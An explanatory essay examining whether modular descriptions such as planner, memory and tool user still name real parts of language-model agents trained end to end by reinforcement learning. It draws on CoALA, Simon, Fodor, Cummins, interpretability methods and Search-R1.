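# Whether modular cognitive descriptions still apply to end-to-end trained agents

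## What are modular descriptions of agents, and what did end-to-end training change?

A modular description of an AI agent divides it into parts with different jobs. These are usually a planner that works out the steps towards a goal, a memory that keeps information for later steps, and a tool user that operates search engines, calculators and other programs. In the first agents built on language models, in the early 2020s, these names were close to literal, because engineers wrote a piece of code or a prompt for each job and named it after the job. Since about 2024, developers have also trained single models to do all of these jobs by rewarding them for finishing whole tasks. People still talk about the planner and the memory of these newer agents, but it is unclear whether those words refer to anything inside them.

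### How a language-model agent runs

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as integers, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program generates text by repeatedly drawing one of these tokens, adding it to the sequence and running the model again. The model stores nothing between requests. An agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. This software, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls, stores text and determines what the model reads.

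*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, notes on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its settings (for instance, a request to run the command that lists the files in a folder). The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness reads the call, runs the command and adds the output, which agent researchers call an observation, to the end of the prompt. The harness then sends the whole prompt back to the model, and the loop continues until the model produces a message with no tool call.

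The prompt grows with every pass, and each model has a context window, which is the most text it can read at once. One request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, so a long task can outgrow the window. Context management is deciding what text to keep, shorten, delete or fetch when that happens. Codex uses compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. In an early version, the user had to start compaction manually, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. The list now includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read, which Bolin describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

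### CoALA

Sumers, Yao and colleagues set out a detailed version of the modular view, called CoALA, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). They adapted it from production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules, and in particular from Soar, a 1980s architecture that matches stored rules against a working memory to find possible actions, then ranks them and carries out the best one.

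CoALA divides an agent's memory into four kinds. Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as recent observations, goals, and the results of reasoning so far. It is a data structure in the harness that persists across calls to the model, and the harness builds every prompt from part of it. This makes it different from the context window, which some earlier prompting methods used as working memory. Episodic memory keeps records of past events, such as earlier attempts at a game. Semantic memory keeps facts about the world and about the agent. Procedural memory is the agent's know-how, held in its code and in the weights of the language model (the billions of numbers that training sets).

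An agent's actions are external or internal. External actions, which CoALA also calls grounding, interact with the outside world, for example by moving a robot arm, talking to a person, or loading a web page. Internal actions work on the agent's memories. Retrieval copies something from a long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning uses the language model to process the contents of working memory and writes the result back there. Learning writes to a long-term memory.

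A decision cycle ties these together:

1. Propose. The agent generates one or more candidate actions, usually by prompting the model for them.
2. Evaluate. Each candidate gets a value, which may come from a fixed rule, from the probability the model gives to the candidate, from a separately trained scoring function or from further reasoning.
3. Select. The agent takes the candidate with the highest value, or holds a vote among several samples, or rejects them all and goes back to proposing.
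4. Execute. The harness runs the code for the chosen action, an observation may come back, and the cycle starts again.

Few of the agents that Sumers and colleagues survey use the whole cycle. ReAct, an agent design from 2022, has the model write a line of reasoning and then an action, with no evaluation or selection and no long-term memory that it can write to. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, has the model propose several partial solutions to a puzzle and score them, while an ordinary search program keeps track of the branches and backs out of dead ends. Both designs plan, in CoALA's terms, so the word "planner" already covered rather different things in 2023. An engineer can point to the lines of code that do the searching in Tree of Thoughts, while the plan in ReAct is a sentence written by the model.

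CoALA also leaves some latitude in where to draw the boundaries between parts. It treats Wikipedia as an external environment because other people can change it without warning, but an offline copy that only the agent may edit counts as internal memory. Two prompts that depend on each other, one for proposing and one for evaluating, belong to one agent. If each would be useful alone, it may make more sense to speak of two agents. Sumers and colleagues add that practitioners may choose the framing they prefer, provided they use it consistently. They recommend building agents in modules mostly because standard parts are easier to reuse, test and compare. This advice concerns the design of agents and is separate from the question of what happens inside the language model, which they raise mainly in a thought experiment about a future model that does all of CoALA's work in its own neurons.

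### What end-to-end training changed

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, survey how agents moved away from this kind of construction, and give a definition for each side of the change. A pipeline agent, whose planning, memory and tool use follow hand-written code or prompts, satisfies

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

Here a is the action the agent finally takes, θ is the language model's weights, and π is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. So π_θ is the policy that the model's weights produce. The function f_pipeline is everything the engineer put around the model: the code that calls it, the templates that frame its input, and the checks that rework its output before the agent acts.

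For the newer agents, which they call model-native, the definition is

π_agent ≡ π_θ

The sign ≡ means that the agent's policy is identical to the model's policy, with no hand-written function in between. Given a state s, the model produces an action a with probability π_θ(a|s). For a language model, the state is the text so far, including the task and the observations, and the action is more text, which may include a tool call.

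How does a model come to do this? One way is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. For a task such as writing a research report, a complete worked example would have to include every search, every dead end and every change of mind, and people who could write thousands of those are expensive. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for them. The model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high scores more frequent. Sang and colleagues write the aim as

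θ* = arg max_θ E_{τ∼π_θ}[R(τ)]

where τ (a trajectory) is one whole attempt from the question to the answer, R(τ) is the reward for that attempt, and E is the average over the attempts that a model with weights θ tends to produce. The weights that make this average as high as possible are θ*. With an outcome reward, R depends only on how the attempt ended: whether the answer matches a known one, say, or whether a program passes its tests. A process reward scores the steps along the way, and for that someone has to settle what a good step looks like.

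Suppose the model tries one question eight times and gets it right twice. Each right attempt earns 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt with this average. The two right attempts are 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below. Training then shifts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable (the full algorithm also rescales these differences). In the simplest version, every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it belonged to a plan, a search query or a note on what a page contained.

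Labels such as "planner" and "memory" are hard to apply to end-to-end trained agents because the outcome reward carries no information about such modules. If the network develops a division of labour, it does so because the division helped to get answers right, and it need not match the one an engineer would have designed. However, as Sang and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, and that text is full of people making plans and taking notes. The model may well have learned human ways of dividing up a task from this text, before receiving any reward.

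π_agent ≡ π_θ is best read as a limit that agents approach, because any agent that acts outside its own text also relies on software around the model. Codex, for example, has a harness that runs commands and compacts the history. Sang and colleagues describe the change as progressive and expect the surrounding software to keep supplying connections to tools and records of what an agent did. They even report a partial return to training a planner separately from whatever executes its calls. Their f_pipeline also includes prompts. An agent that follows the ReAct pattern because of its prompt can run through the same loop of reasoning, call and observation as an agent that learned the pattern from reward. The two differ in how the model came by the behaviour, and neither formula describes what goes on inside the model.

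### One task in two agents

Suppose a user asks whether the older of a town's two railway bridges had the same designer as the town hall.

In a pipeline agent for research, the code might insert the question into a template that instructs the model to split it into smaller ones. A parser then turns the reply into a list: find the bridges, find their dates, find the designer of the older one, find the architect of the town hall. For each item, the code has the model write a search query, sends it to a search engine, extracts the relevant passages from the results and stores them in a database. Finally, it retrieves the passages that best match the original question and inserts them into another template, from which the model writes the answer. If a search reveals that the town once had a third bridge, the list doesn't change unless the engineer planned for such a case. Sang and colleagues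 consider this rigidity the main weakness of pipelines and easy debugging one of their strengths. The early versions of Google's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, used an engineered pipeline.

OpenAI's product of the same name instead used a model that OpenAI had trained for the whole research process. Such an agent receives the question along with descriptions of a search tool and a page reader. The model writes some reasoning and a search call, and the harness returns the results. One result mentions a third bridge, so the model writes a query about it. A few calls later, the context window contains the dates but no designer, so the model tries a newspaper archive. The agent doesn't need a list of smaller questions to do this. The loop stops when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

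The familiar labels fall in these places:

| Label | Pipeline agent | End-to-end trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The splitting template and the list that the parser makes from the reply | Perhaps the written reasoning, perhaps something inside the network, perhaps no single thing |
| Memory | The database, with the code that files and fetches passages | The text in the context window, together with whatever shortens it; perhaps something inside the network as well |
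| Tool user | The query template, the parser and the function that contacts the search engine | The model, which writes the calls, and the harness, which runs them |

An engineer can check the middle column by deleting components. Without the database, for example, the last template is empty but the list of smaller questions is unchanged. For the right-hand column, an engineer can delete text or change the harness, but checking each claim marked "perhaps" requires examining the network itself.

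### The parts of a network and the tools for examining them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside these networks. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes its aim as reverse-engineering a model's computations into processes people can follow, by tracing a prediction to a small set of components.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both add their results to the vector that was already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this as

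x^(l+1) = x^l + attention(x^l) + feedforward(x^l + attention(x^l))

where x^l is what the vectors contain on entering layer l. (The formula omits some rescaling steps.) The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. For a sense of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. An attention head is one of several units within an attention block. It reads from the current and earlier positions in the text and adds what it finds to the current one, with some of its weights governing where it reads and others governing what it carries over. The feed-forward block treats each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into scores for the next token.

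A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers often look for meaning in directions, which are patterns across many activations, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues explain these mixed responses by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that overlap only slightly.

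Four tools come up again and again in the research:

- A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from activations, for example whether the network currently represents the north bridge as the older one. A successful probe establishes that the information is there to read.
- Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In the version that *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes, the researcher prepares a clean and a corrupted input that differ in one controlled respect, runs the corrupted one, and swaps in the clean run's activations at a chosen layer. If the clean output comes back, that layer matters for the behaviour.
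- Ablation removes or zeroes a component or a direction, to find out what the network can no longer do.
- Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) defines it, in order to push behaviour a particular way. Researchers commonly obtain the vector by subtracting the activations under one condition from those under a contrasting one.

Patching, ablation and steering give causal evidence because they change the network, but that evidence is limited. Patching results depend on the inputs chosen, the size of the piece swapped and the measure of success. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) therefore treats them as evidence that an activation contributes under a given setup, which does not explain the model's whole procedure.

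Cognitive terms also appear at this level. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, while *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the same vector to an addressable memory, because attention heads can write to one portion of it and read from another. "Memory" can also refer to a pipeline agent's database or any of CoALA's four stores, so people arguing over whether an agent has a memory can easily mean different things by the word.

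### Where a function can live, and what a label can name

A function such as planning, or holding a result for later, can be located in the harness, in written text, or in the model's activations. In the harness, it consists of code and stored data. The written text is the reasoning, notes and observations that the model reads back from its context window. Functions in the activations are not visible in the transcript, and planning of this kind is called latent planning. CoALA includes the weights in procedural memory because they underlie what the activations do. But the weights normally stay the same throughout a task, so they cannot hold what the agent has just learned.

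In any of these places, a label can be right to different degrees. In the weakest sense, it names a functional role, which is a job done somewhere in the system, whatever carries it out. For example, an agent that works out which bridge is older and then looks up that bridge's designer has something that holds the intermediate result. We can infer this from the agent's behaviour, but we can't yet infer anything about its parts.

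A functional part is a set of identifiable states or components that carry out a role and that a researcher can alter with selective effect. For example, a direction in the residual stream that encodes which bridge is older would be a functional part if reversing it made the agent look for the other bridge's designer without otherwise changing its behavior. It would count even though the layers and heads that use it also do other work. A separate module is a functional part with its own components and a narrow interface to the rest of the system. The pipeline agent's database is a separate module because it has its own code and storage, and passages enter and leave through a couple of functions.

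The remaining possibility is that the label only describes the agent's behaviour. Someone who crosses an unfamiliar town by turning towards the church tower at every corner leaves a path that looks planned, even though they never planned a route. An agent's searches could look planned in the same way if each call were a sensible response to the text so far and there were no plan in the text or the activations.

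These answers can differ between parts of a single agent. Bolin's list of Codex's tools shows that the model has one called `update_plan`. The tool is a separate module, a few lines of code with a defined input. The plan the model writes into it is text, which might guide later steps or might sit in the context window without affecting them. If an engineer removed the tool, the model could still write a plan in its reasoning, or keep following a plan in its activations, if it has one there.

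## What would show that a label names a real part?

Unlike a harness, a trained network has no code that lists its parts. Anyone who claims it contains a planner needs a standard for what counts as a part and a way to test whether something in the network meets that standard. Philosophers and cognitive scientists worked on both problems for decades before language models existed, mostly to understand the human mind.

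### Where one part ends and another begins

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon defined parts by how strongly things interact. He wanted an account that would suit companies and molecules as well as minds. In what he called a nearly decomposable system, links are strong within each subsystem and weak, but not negligible, between subsystems.

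Herbert Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their overall temperatures, which can be measured with one thermometer per room.

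Simon writes r_ij for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large values of r_ij form square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every value outside the blocks is at most a small number ε. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, with invented rates of 10 across each partition and 0.1 across the one stretch of wall between the rooms. A temperature difference within a room shrinks at a rate of about 2 × 10 = 20, while the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks at about 0.1, which is 200 times slower.

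A planner would be a part in this sense if the components that work out the next step interacted strongly with each other and passed on little more than the result. Suppose the agent researching the railway bridges compares a newspaper archive with a local history society and chooses the archive. Whatever writes the search query should need only that choice. If details of the rejected option also changed the query, the planner would be less separate from the rest of the system. The choice of ε sets how much of this influence is allowed, and Simon notes that fewer systems qualify as ε gets smaller.

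The wiring of a transformer doesn't mark out any such blocks, since all the layers share one residual stream, but this alone doesn't settle whether they exist. Simon faced a similar difficulty in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors, and he adjusted his notion of decomposability to allow for it. The test is how much one group of components actually affects another while the model runs.

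Simon also gave a reason to expect complex systems to have parts. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Hora, who builds stable groups of ten, completes nine groups out of ten. Tempus, who builds each watch in one go, completes 44 in a million attempts and takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. It is doubtful how far this argument applies to neural networks, because training adjusts the weights a little at a time and doesn't usually lose everything when interrupted. Simon also left open whether the world is hierarchical or we overlook whatever isn't because we can't understand it. Interpretability researchers who search a network for parts could likewise overlook whatever isn't organized that way.

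The philosopher Jerry Fodor was more concerned with what information a module can use. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a mental module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use that database and current input from the senses, but it cannot access at least some of what the person knows. Fodor calls this informational encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) treats modularity as a matter of degree. It associates modules with a cluster of features (nine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind*), including fast processing, mandatory operation and characteristic patterns of breakdown.

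By this standard, the planner in a pipeline agent is quite modular, because later search results normally don't reach it. An end-to-end trained agent would need something comparable in its activations, such as a plan that persists despite contrary evidence in the context window, though that would be a defect for most tasks.

Fodor didn't expect planning to be encapsulated in people either. He held that thought and problem solving draw on information from anywhere and usually involve diffuse structures in the brain. An unencapsulated planner could still be what he called a horizontal faculty. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that such a faculty produces its own kind of effect in every subject area, whereas a vertical faculty is confined to one. So if a network's planning depends on everything in the context window, that counts against a Fodorian module but leaves other kinds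 of planner possible.

### From a job to the thing that does it

A border doesn't make something a planner, since a memory has borders too. For that we need an account of functions, and Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), gave an influential one. To explain how an assembly line makes its product, we break the work into tasks, say which worker or machine can do each task, and describe how the line organises them. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whichever of them this explanation relies on. More exactly:

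x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, just in case x can φ in s, and A adequately explains s's capacity to ψ partly by citing x's capacity to φ.

For the research agent, s is the agent, ψ is answering questions that take several searches, and φ is choosing what to find out next. If a component x can do φ, and this helps explain how the agent does ψ, then x functions as a planner in that explanation. An explanation of another ability might give the same component a different function.

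Some true analyses are not worth having. According to Cummins, an analysis is more interesting the simpler its component abilities are compared with the ability it explains, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the explanation depends on how they are organised. "The agent plans well because it contains a planner" does badly on all three criteria. A better analysis would break planning into keeping a goal, comparing it with what the agent has found, and picking the largest difference.

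Cummins also allows for functions without components. When someone bakes a cake by following a recipe, stirring has a function, but the whole person does it rather than one part of them. An agent might plan in the same way, with the entire network working on each step in turn. "Planning" would then name a functional role that no particular part of the network fills.

Behaviour often isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Fodor describes two machines that both add numbers, one by measuring voltages in a circuit and the other through a series of smaller computations. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs can't tell them apart. Psychologists can get some evidence from timing, since a machine that multiplies by repeated addition slows down when the multiplier grows. A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so its timing is less informative, although its errors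 may still provide hints.

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, make a stronger demand. They argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once the missing structure is filled in. On this view "planner" is a placeholder, and researchers still have to find the structures that do the planning. But a sketch can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) distinguishes how complete a model is from whether it describes how a system actually works or only how it possibly could. A diagram of an end-to-end trained agent with boxes for planner and memory starts out as a how-possibly model. It describes something that would behave in the right way, but the boxes may correspond to nothing in the network.

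Several philosophers reject the stronger demand. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* defends psychological models that are not mechanistic but still meet the standards for good explanations. *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* (2020) casts doubt on whether such models fit smoothly into neuroscience, because the two fields use different concepts and test their models differently. In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis treats functional analysis and mechanistic explanation as two varieties of explanation by idealised models. In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structure does not make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation, but she adds that functional analysis involves the structure of the task in a way that mechanistic explanation does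 not.

Rumana's point about tasks is helpful here. "The agent looked for the dates first because it needed them to pick the right bridge" can be a good explanation without mentioning any components. It relies on the structure of the question, which is the same for every agent that tries to answer it, so it can't support the claim that this agent has a planner inside. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of real patterns, the label would have some lesser kind of reality if it predicted well, but the claim about a planner inside the agent would still need evidence about the agent's components.

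### Five tests

Suppose researchers suspect that a certain pattern in the bridge agent's activations encodes its next sub-goal, finding out when the bridges were built. They could check this with five tests, each stricter than the last.

| Test | What the researchers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Train a probe on the pattern | The probe identifies the sub-goal on new questions, before the agent writes it |
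| Use | Replace the pattern with one from another run | The agent's next search changes |
| Selectivity | Remove the pattern and measure several abilities | The agent searches in a poor order but still writes valid tool calls |
| Generality | Repeat the experiment on programming and travel tasks | The same pattern affects the choice of steps there too |
| Redirection | Insert the pattern for "find the town hall's architect" | The agent makes a sensible search for the architect |

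Showing that a label names a functional role doesn't require any of these tests, because an analysis of the agent's behaviour can establish the role. Showing that it names a functional part requires passing at least the tests of use and selectivity. Generality affects which name is appropriate. A pattern that sets the next step only in questions about bridges could be a real part, but "planner" would be too broad a name for it. Redirection is harder to pass than use. Almost any interference can change a search, but a coherent search for the new target suggests that the pattern carries the sub-goal itself.

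A separate module also needs its own components and a narrow interface. One way to check for these is to replace the whole part. An engineer can replace a pipeline agent's database with a different one, as long as the new one accepts and returns passages in the same format. Replacing a group of attention heads this way would be much harder, because training fitted them to the rest of the network. Even a part that passed every test might not have a unique description, because several explanations can provably fit the same network.

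Probes are easy to train, so decoding is often the first evidence available, but it is also the weakest. Doctors learn about the state of a heart by listening to it, although its sounds don't help move the blood. Cummins uses those sounds as an example of an effect that is not normally a function. Similarly, a probe may pick up information that the network produces as a by-product and never uses.

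A probe can also predict the next sub-goal from the wording of the question alone. Suppose that 90% of the questions containing the word "older" require a search for dates. A probe that only detects "older" will then be right about the next sub-goal for 90% of those questions, even if the network has not formed any sub-goal. Researchers can guard against this by testing the probe on questions where the wording suggests one sub-goal and the task requires another. They would still need an intervention to find out whether the network uses the information the probe detects, and in experiments on how language models write rhymes, probing and patching have disagreed. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a simple classifier can miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way.

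### Double dissociation

Neuropsychology offers a useful design for testing selectivity. Fodor cites the aphasias and agnosias, which are disorders of language and of recognition, as breakdowns specific to one domain. The evidence is better when one injury impairs ability X but spares Y and another impairs Y but spares X, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

Researchers can produce the injuries in a network by ablation. In the invented example below, an intact agent scores 90% both at ordering steps correctly and at recalling a result from earlier in the task.

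| Invented numbers | Orders steps correctly | Recalls an earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Component A removed | 35% | 88% |
| Component B removed | 87% | 40% |

Removing A lowers the ordering score by 55 points and the recall score by 2. Removing B lowers them by 3 and 50. Separate modules for planning and memory would produce this pattern.

The row for A is not enough on its own, because both abilities might use one resource, with ordering needing more of it, say 80 units against 30 for recall. An injury that leaves 50 units would then ruin ordering and spare recall. No injury to that resource could do the reverse, because anything below 30 units is also below 80. The row for B therefore rules out a single shared resource as the explanation, as long as having more of the resource never makes either ability worse.

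Suppose instead that removing A cut ordering to 45% and recall to 42%, while removing B changed neither. A might be a shared resource, such as whatever keeps the goal available to both abilities, or the ablation might have damaged the network in general. Both explanations fit these scores, so the researchers need a control task that should not depend on A, such as writing grammatical sentences. A shared resource is more likely if the agent still does this as well as before, and general damage is more likely if its grammar collapses too. The researchers should also remove randomly chosen components of similar size, because if that does just as much harm, the effect is not specific to A.

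A double dissociation doesn't by itself prove that A and B are separate modules. Two directions in the residual stream could produce one as separate functional parts, even if the same layers wrote and read both. To show separate modules, researchers would also have to find distinct components for A and B and weak links between them, as Simon required of the rooms in his building example.

### Distributed parts and backups

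Researchers can also miss a part by removing the wrong thing. Imagine that a network stores two quantities, p for its plan and m for its memory, in two neurons:

h₁ = p + m and h₂ = p − m

If p = 3 and m = 1, the neurons have the values 4 and 2. Later layers recover the plan as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and the memory as (h₁ − h₂)/2. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the plan 1 and the memory −1, so both are wrong. Zeroing the second neuron also makes both wrong. The plan can still be removed without changing the memory, even though these tests make the two look inseparable. Subtracting 3 from both neurons leaves 1 and −1, which gives a plan of 0 and a memory of 1.

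So a functional part can be spread over many neurons that all have other functions too. The part here is a direction, which passes the selectivity test even though neither neuron would. Philosophers who use a permissive notion of mechanism likewise accept parts without neat boundaries, provided that researchers can detect them reliably. In a real network, the directions may overlap, so that removing one also removes some of the other, and selectivity becomes a matter of degree. Another problem is that with thousands of activations to combine, someone who searches long enough will find a direction that seems to fit almost any label. Testing the direction on tasks not used to find it gives some protection against this.

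Backups can also make ablation results misleading. Fodor warned of a similar problem in experiments on perception, which must test the system that perception normally uses and not a backup that takes over when the stimulus is too poor. Suppose that component C adds 4 points to the model's score for the right search, while component D adds nothing when C is working but 3.5 points when C is removed. Removing C alone lowers the score by only 0.5 and removing D alone changes nothing, so neither seems important, even though removing both lowers the score by 4.

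Researchers can look for backups by removing components in pairs, but a network with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs. Redirecting a component may be quicker. If D responds only when C is inactive, then giving C the wrong sub-goal leaves D inactive, and the agent follows the wrong sub-goal. That would show that the agent normally relies on C, even though it performs almost as well when C is removed.

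## What do search and tool use become when they are trained into the model?

The transcript shows every tool call but not whether anything in the network fits the label "tool user", even though that label seems the easiest to check. Training by reward leaves the model to decide whether to search, so whether the label fits depends on what the model learned.

### How reward teaches a model to search

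*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. Half the training questions were queries that people had typed into Google, and the rest were questions that take more than one step to answer. The search engine searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages per query.

Every prompt begins with a short template. It instructs the model to reason first, to put any search query between two markers and its final answer between two others, and it allows as many searches as the model wants. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out advice on which questions need a search or how to break a question up. One attempt then goes like this:

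1. The model writes until it produces the marker that closes a query, the marker that closes an answer, or the token that ends the text.
2. If it closed a query, a parser copies out the words between the query markers and sends them to the search engine. The harness adds the three passages to the text, inside markers of their own, and the model continues from there.
3. If it closed an answer, the attempt is over.
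4. If it did neither, the harness adds a fixed sentence admitting a wrong action and proposing to rethink, and the model tries again.
5. After a set number of actions, the harness stops the attempt in any case.

The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one exactly and 0 if it doesn't. Searching earns nothing by itself, and neither does a sensible query. In simple form, training looks for the weights θ that give the highest value of

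E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where x is the question, y is the whole attempt and r is the reward. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this training, and β sets the price of moving.

Much of y is text that the model didn't write. Suppose an attempt contains 120 tokens of reasoning, queries and answer, and 600 tokens of retrieved passages. If training treated all 720 alike, a correct answer would make the passages more probable too, and the model would be learning to produce encyclopedia text of its own. Jin and colleagues therefore give each token y_t an indicator I(y_t), which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if the search engine returned it. Leaving aside a clipping step that limits the size of each change, and the KL term, the update follows

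(1 / Σ I(y_t)) · Σ I(y_t) · A_t · ∇ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here A_t is the credit for token t, and the gradient ∇ log π_θ is the change in the weights that would make the token more probable. Only the 120 tokens count toward the update, but the passages still matter as input, because y_<t contains everything before token t, including whatever the search returned. The 7B model's average score was 0.431 with this masking and 0.343 in a run without it.

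To compute the credit A_t, Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the likely reward from each point in an attempt. A query can receive its own credit if the attempt then goes better than the critic predicted. They also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization, which doesn't use a critic. The model learned faster with it, but the reward collapsed in long runs.

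In this set-up, an attempt at the question about the railway bridges that names the wrong designer from memory earns 0. If another attempt looks up the dates, then the designer of the older bridge, and answers correctly, the update makes the model more likely to write a query at those points. Nobody has told it that the question has several steps. The 7B model's responses became shorter over the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler, then longer as it searched more often. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, describes a similar method that also gives the model no worked examples of reasoning to copy.

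### How much the training adds

Jin and colleagues tested the models on seven question sets, five of which they hadn't used for training. The baselines include retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches once for the question and puts the results in the prompt, and two prompting methods, IRCoT and Search-o1, in which a model that hasn't been trained to search alternates between reasoning and searching.

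| Method, with a 7B model | Who directs the search | Trained by reward? | Average share of exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No search | No | 0.181 |
| Search-o1 | The model, from a prompt | No | 0.206 |
| IRCoT | The model, from a prompt | No | 0.239 |
| Reward training without search | No search | Yes | 0.276 |
| RAG | Fixed code | No | 0.304 |
| Search-R1 | The model | Yes | 0.431 |

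Before training, the model scored lower when it directed its own searches, under either prompting method, than with RAG, which gives it no choice. After training, directing its own searches gave the best result, 41% above RAG in relative terms. This is decent evidence that the model learned something about searching. But none of these baselines combines reward training with a fixed search step, so some of the gain could come from reading passages better or from learning to phrase answers the way an exact match requires. The smaller model gained less. Its best version, trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, averaged 0.336 against 0.270 for RAG. On Bamboogle, one of the multi-step sets, it scored 0.232, while the untrained model with Search-o1's prompting scored 0.320.

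A newer method moves the scaffolding into the model in stages. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to write worked solutions to three questions, including searches, and put them in the prompt at the start of training. They then removed these examples during training until none remained, so behaviour that had depended on the prompt came to depend on the weights.

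Averaged over five question sets, their 7B model got 49.1% of answers exactly right, compared with 38.2% for Search-R1. The size of this lead is doubtful. Ye and colleagues write that they gave all models live Google results, but the Search-R1 scores they report are identical on every set to those Jin and colleagues had published for a model searching Wikipedia from 2018. Part of the difference may therefore come from a better search engine.

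Their reward also differs from a pure outcome reward because it is a weighted sum of accuracy and format, and the format score drops if the attempt contains no search. A correct answer from memory therefore scores lower than the same answer after a needless search. The engineer's judgment about when to search is now built into the reward instead of the code, so the model searches partly because searching was directly rewarded. Search-R1 is the cleaner case, since its reward depends on the answer alone.

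### What moves inside and what stays outside

After training of this kind, the model determines when to search, what query to use, and when to stop and answer. In a RAG pipeline, the code determines all three by searching once, at the start, with the question as the query. In Search-R1, the model only partly controls when to stop, because the harness also limits the number of actions.

The search engine remains a fully separate module outside the model, with its own data and code. It receives a query and returns passages. Engineers can replace it without changing the model (one project used Wikipedia and another used Google), although a model may have fitted its queries to the engine it trained with. The parser is also a separate module. The loss mask follows the same boundary, marking each token as belonging to the model or to the tool.

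Permissions also stay in the harness after training. Training a model to avoid certain calls only makes them less likely, whereas a check in the harness applies to every call. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a harness can handle a suspect call: block it, ask the user to confirm it, switch to a fallback, or prompt the model to repair it.

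The tool and the mechanism for calling it are still as modular as they were in the old "tool user", but it is an open question whether the decision to call the tool is also modular.

### Keeping the planner separate

*PEARL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between a planner and an executor instead of giving it all to one model. The planner reads the question and writes the entire plan before anything runs, as a list of steps that each have a goal and a tool. The executor then works through the list. In an earlier offline phase, it tried each tool for up to ten rounds and collected examples of calls that worked.

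Only the planner is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward comes from comparing its plan with a reference plan. If the reference has m steps, each step that names the same tool as the reference at that position adds 1/m to the reward. If the reference uses tools A, B, C, D, a plan of A, B, D, D scores 0.75. A plan that starts with a harmless extra lookup and then uses A, B, C, D scores 0 if the extra tool isn't A, because every later tool is one position late. The reward also ignores how the planner words the goals.

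Wang and colleagues tested this on ToolHop, a set of 995 questions that need about four tool calls each, and on 100 tasks adapted from another benchmark, T-Eval.

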